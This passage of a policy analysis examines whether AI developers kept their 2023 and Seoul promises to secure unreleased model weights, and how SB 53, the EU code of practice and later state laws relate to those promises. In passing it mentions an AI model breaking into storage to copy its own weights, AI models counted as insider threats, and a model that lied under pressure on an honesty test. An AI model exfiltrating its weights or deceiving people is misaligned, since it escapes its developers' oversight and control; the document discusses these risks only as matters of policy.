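A high score doesn't mean strong security. The researchers warn that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. Google, for example, earned its 75% largely by tying its danger levels to RAND's security levels. But according to METR's December 2025 comparison, it recommends only RAND's second level for a model that could help people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons. That level isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or malicious employees. Google may protect such a model better in practice, but its framework doesn't commit it to do so.

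Meta's 75% also deserves some scepticism, because the company promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that clause, Meta could spend too little on security and still argue that it had kept its promise.

G42 received the top score, and the researchers disclose a conflict of interest because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The score isn't implausible, but it would have been better if someone else had scored that framework.

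### How many frameworks name an attacker

METR found security measures for model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Naver's. It found capability thresholds in nine, all of which also have security measures. So fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published both a description of dangerous capabilities and a plan for securing the weights. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this count is slightly strict.

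METR didn't count how many companies say whom they are defending against, but it quotes the relevant passages, and they give these totals:

| In the passages METR quotes | Frameworks, out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Security measures for weights | 11 |
| A particular kind of outside attacker | 5, or 6 with Google's use of RAND's levels |
| States among the attackers | 3, or 4 with Google |
| Insiders | 3, or 4 with Google |

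A company may name more attackers elsewhere in its framework. Even so, these totals are low for companies whose promise mentions insider threats outright.

Most of the companies' references to state attackers are also qualified. Anthropic's ASL-3 level covers only state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which excludes an intelligence service that targets Anthropic specifically. Magic promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". Google recommends the security level meant to stop intelligence services only for AI that could fully automate its research teams' work, and adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Only G42 promises, without such a qualification, to resist state-backed thieves.

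### What the frameworks reveal about current practice

A few frameworks describe security measures already in place as well as planned ones. Amazon devoted nearly three pages to its existing security. In the passages METR quotes, Amazon says its engineers must belong to approved groups and log in with hardware tokens before they can work with model data. It also says it encrypts the copies of a model saved during training. Cohere wrote that it restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems.

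That is more than either company had disclosed in response to the White House promise. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, both would probably now earn the point for limited access that they missed in that study. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted disclosures that the White House text had not.

xAI's framework shows how little such a statement can be worth. The company claims that it already meets its standard of stopping a motivated non-state thief. But it described none of the measures behind this claim, so the SaferAI researchers gave it 0% for them.

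### Whether the companies carried out their plans

The clearest case of a company acting on its framework came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with dangerous weapons. According to the paper on China, it turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, including better security for the model's weights. Anthropic defines that level as covering threats from organised criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. It later published a report describing some of the defences. This roughly follows the Seoul text's sequence of a threshold, a test, stronger security and a public account.

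OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that all three developers had recently strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. The companies said the changes included better security. At least three signatories have therefore publicly reported acting on their plans, although readers must rely on the companies' own accounts of how well the security works.

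When SaferAI scored the frameworks, most outside verification was still only planned. Anthropic expected independent experts to check its list of threats and test its controls, but had not made these audits mandatory. OpenAI required independent security audits for models at its "High" level but gave no detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who could at least tell a company's board whether the access list for the weights matched the one in the framework.

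There is good reason to want confirmation, because outsiders have disputed whether several companies kept to other parts of their frameworks. Gallagher describes three cases:

- xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code.
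- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Critics said its framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.
- Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode the same month. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but it first pointed to those of an older model. It later said it had run more.

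None of these disputes concerns model weights, probably because outsiders can't easily check how well companies protect them. Critics could challenge xAI because its promise contained a number and the model's score was public, and they could challenge Google because anyone could see that the new version was better. But outsiders cannot tell from a release how many employees can copy the weights or whether the monitoring works. If a company failed to carry out the security measures in its framework, they would probably learn of it only through a leak, a whistleblower or a theft.

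The companies also decide whether a model has reached the threshold that requires better security. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 supports his view, because the company chose the stronger, more expensive security when its tests were unclear. A developer under more financial strain might not do the same, and nobody outside the company would see it make that decision.

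According to Gallagher, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* still described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and outside assessments of compliance as limited.

### When companies change their frameworks

The Seoul text allows approaches to "evolve" if the companies announce and explain the changes. This separate reporting duty is important for security because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first.

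The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They complain that unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, readers can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. xAI's draft, for example, set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks.

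The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures, which had included security for model weights, were inadequate. METR had counted Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, so the number is presumably now seven, unless another company has added such conditions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Giving this reason satisfies the duty to explain, but the reason is harder to reconcile with paragraph IV. Companies promised there to stop if the risk stays too high, with no exception for those whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets its approach to the paragraphs evolve, but "evolve" would have to be read broadly to include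 dropping a commitment.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. SaferAI's comparison is the most thorough, and Anthropic came first in it, but the scores for Anthropic are based on the fourth version and are now out of date.

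## Whether later laws have replaced the promises

According to the July 2023 White House text, the companies intended to keep the White House commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws on advanced AI. If one of these laws meets that condition, the promise to guard model weights may already have ended for some of the companies that made it.

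### What would end the promise

To replace the promise on weights, a rule must cover the security of unreleased weights, bind the companies that made the promise, and impose a legal duty that is already in effect. This excludes voluntary codes and laws that have not yet taken effect.

"Regulations" almost certainly includes statutes as well as agency rules, because the same document calls for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". It is less clear whether state or foreign statutes count. The drafters probably had Congress in mind, since the companies made their promise to the American government, which wrote that it would pursue bipartisan legislation, but they didn't exclude state or foreign law.

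The clause also treats the eight commitments as a group, although they range from securing model weights to labelling AI-generated images. A law covering all eight would be hard to find, so it is more practical to consider the commitments separately and ask whether a law has replaced the one on weights.

The word "issues" is a bigger problem, because a law could deal with weight security, require much less than the promise did, and still end the promise. California's legislators wrote a more careful replacement clause into their AI law, SB 53. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state officials may let developers follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. They must withdraw that permission if the rule stops qualifying. The 2023 clause has no such condition,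 and it names nobody to decide when the promise has ended.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the vocabulary of the 2023 commitments. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

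"Unreleased model weights" is the White House phrase, and "internal or external parties" covers the same insider threats and cyberattacks. The word "modification" is new and extends the duty to cover tampering with the weights, even if no copy is taken.

The law defines "model weight" but not "unreleased", so the old dispute over whether the weights of a model sold as an online service are unreleased now applies to the law too. The broad reading, under which weights stay unreleased until the company publishes them, is again the better one, because the law counts the "storage" of a model among the possible sources of catastrophic risk. The law also contains some evidence for the other reading. It requires developers to publish the "release date" of each new frontier model they deploy, which suggests that a model on sale has been released.

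SB 53 does not specify which attackers developers must guard against, since "external parties" could mean teenagers or an intelligence service. It also sets no minimum level of security. Cedar, the hypothetical start-up that protects its weights badly, could write in its framework that one employee checks the access records on Friday afternoons, and it would comply with this part of the law as long as the employee did so.

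But if the employee stopped checking, Cedar would be breaking the law as well as its promise. SB 53 bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, whereas in 2023 lawyers could only speculate about whether the FTC would act on a false claim. SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a violation, so someone at Cedar who knew that nobody had opened the records for a month could tell the attorney general.

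The law probably wouldn't apply to Cedar. The framework duty covers only developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they said such companies might pose catastrophic risks later.

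Companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing, which they rarely could with the White House promise.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

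The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that rejects the code must still show in some other way that its security is adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

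The security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* settles several questions that the 2023 drafters left open. Companies have to protect a model "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model that customers can use online therefore stays covered as long as the company keeps its weights private.

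The European code exempts a model from its security requirements only if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This is a more sensible cut-off than the July 2023 comparison with GPT-4, because a thief could already get something better than the exempt model for free.

The code also requires each company to write down which attackers it is defending against. The list must include three groups:

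- Non-state outsiders. The code describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have substantial hacking infrastructure but no access to the company beforehand. This is close to OC3 on RAND's scale.
- Insiders, from senior managers to industrial spies. The definition includes accidental leaks. It also includes AI models that have access to sensitive resources, which the White House text never mentioned.
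- "Other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do.

States can be included only under the last heading. A company whose model would interest a foreign weapons programme could hardly claim to expect no attention from intelligence services, but a company with a weaker model could leave them out. The Seoul text gave companies a similar choice, but a regulator will now read their reasons.

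The code then covers each duty in the White House paragraph in much more detail. Where the White House text limited access to people whose job required it, under the code companies authorise each person and program individually and review the list at least every six months. The code replaces the "robust" detection programme with specific measures, such as alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, monitoring software on all networks and devices, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. For the "appropriately secure environment", it calls for a register of every stored copy, strong encryption and limits on who can enter the data centre.

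Cedar's Friday check would fall well short of this. But companies can phase the measures in as their models become more capable, and can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. Some of the code's measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate".

A company that follows the code must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company identifies the attackers it is defending against, lists its defences and explains why they are good enough. The code suggests RAND's report as one standard for comparison. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

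### When a company has to report a theft

If a thief copied the weights of a new model from Birch, the hypothetical large company, and Birch found out before anyone had used the copy, the White House promise wouldn't require Birch to tell anybody.

SB 53 doesn't either. The California Legislature counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone later used the stolen copy to kill people, Birch would have 15 days after discovering this to inform California's Office of Emergency Services. In Europe, Samwald and colleagues give a company five days to report a serious breach after learning of it, and they count a theft of weights as one even if nobody is hurt.

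Under California's rule, the state would normally learn that a model had been stolen only after people had been injured. This is a serious gap, because a warning is most useful before the stolen copy is used, when police might still recover it and other developers could check whether the same thief had accessed their systems. The public might not learn of the theft even after injuries, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

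### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's but kept several of their own provisions. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

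Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the California law and the amended New York one. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a framework that addresses cybersecurity. New York and Illinois probably require much the same as California on model weights.

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual compliance audits by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This matters a good deal for weight security because an auditor can see the actual list of who can access the weights, which the public can't. But a compliance audit checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework, so a company with modest plans could pass easily.

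| Rule | Weights covered | Attackers named | What companies must report | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promise, 2023 | Unreleased weights of models above a power threshold | Insiders, but no particular outsider | Nothing about security | Sixteen companies, voluntarily |
| SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Unreleased weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Internal or external parties" | A public framework, and thefts that lead to death or injury | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
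| EU AI Act, as the code explains it, for new models since August 2025 | Unpublished weights of models with systemic risk, unless a better model is free to download | Skilled non-state groups, insiders, others the company expects | Attackers and defences to the AI Office, and thefts within five days | Companies that offer such models in the EU |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Published safety protocols | Developers above the same revenue threshold |
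| SB 315, signed July 2026 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | A public framework, with a yearly outside audit | Large frontier developers |

### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has meanwhile returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All of these companies except xAI had also made the 2023 promise. Eleven of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 promise, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord.

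Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It would monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee these checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

None of the four layers, as quoted there, mentions model weights, theft or insiders. "Cybersecurity" appears in a list with biosecurity and chemical threats, so it refers to what a model could help someone do, not to how well the company protects its servers. The accord therefore neither repeats nor replaces the 2023 security promise.

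There is a small overlap, because the companies also promised to keep their models from hacking computer systems or getting into them in ways nobody intended. That would cover a model that broke into a storage system and copied its own weights, but not a human thief.

The accord also doesn't meet the condition in the expiry clause because it isn't a legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and sets up neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. The signatories wrote that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and could take up weight security at those meetings.

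An earlier arrangement from 2026 is harder to assess. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. The administration had still not published the framework on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The framework may contain terms on the security of model weights, but it could not end the 2023 promise either, because taking part is voluntary.

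### Whether the 2023 promise is still in force

The case that the promise has ended rests mainly on SB 53, a California law that is in effect and deals with the same issue, partly in the same words. It binds at least some of the same companies. Anthropic evidently considers itself bound, since it published its compliance framework partly to meet this law. The 2023 clause requires only that regulations cover substantially the same issues, not that they be as strict. If the clause is read literally and applied to each company separately, it may have released Anthropic from this commitment on 1 January 2026.

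European law strengthens the case that later laws have replaced the promises for companies that sell their models in Europe. A developer that follows the EU code already does nearly everything the White House paragraph called for, so the older promise adds little.

The end of the administration that obtained the promise is a weaker reason to think the promise ended too. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), claims that Trump "eliminated" Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, but those policies can't include promises the companies made themselves.

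The arguments that the promise still stands are stronger. The drafters expected federal rules, but the federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary. California's SB 53 also lacks the specific duties of the 2023 promise. It requires a company to describe how it protects weights from insiders, but not to run a detection programme or limit access to people whose jobs require it. If the promise had ended, a large developer could drop its detection programme without breaking this part of SB 53, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

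The promise also still matters for companies that the laws don't cover. Stability AI and Cohere probably earn too little to meet the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. A company such as Adobe earns enough, but the law applies to it only if it trains a large enough general-purpose model. A law that doesn't apply to a company seems unlikely to have released it from its promise.

In 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, Anthropic said it still stood by the 2023 commitments. This shows that the company didn't think the change of president had ended the promise, but not whether the company thinks the new laws have replaced that promise.

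On balance, the promise is best treated as still in force. The clause was meant to avoid a gap between voluntary promises and binding rules, and ending the promise now would create that gap for the smaller companies. For the largest developers, it would also remove the only American text that specifically calls for an insider threat detection programme. The literal reading is a reasonable defence for a company such as Anthropic, but if Anthropic relies on that reading, it would do better to say so openly.

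SB 53 turns one of the Seoul promises, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty for the largest developers. The legislators noted that the leading companies were already publishing frameworks but that some reported too little. However, the law requires a company only to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, whereas the Seoul companies promised to stop if the risk stayed too high. The EU code has a counterpart to that promise. Companies may proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks, including theft of its weights, to be acceptable.

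The state laws may not last, either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what his administration calls an inconsistent and costly set of state AI rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53 or a court could strike it down. The 2023 clause doesn't provide for reviving a promise if the law that replaced it stops applying. If that happened to SB 53, a company that had treated its promise as finished in January 2026 would no longer have a promise or a California legal duty to guard its weights.
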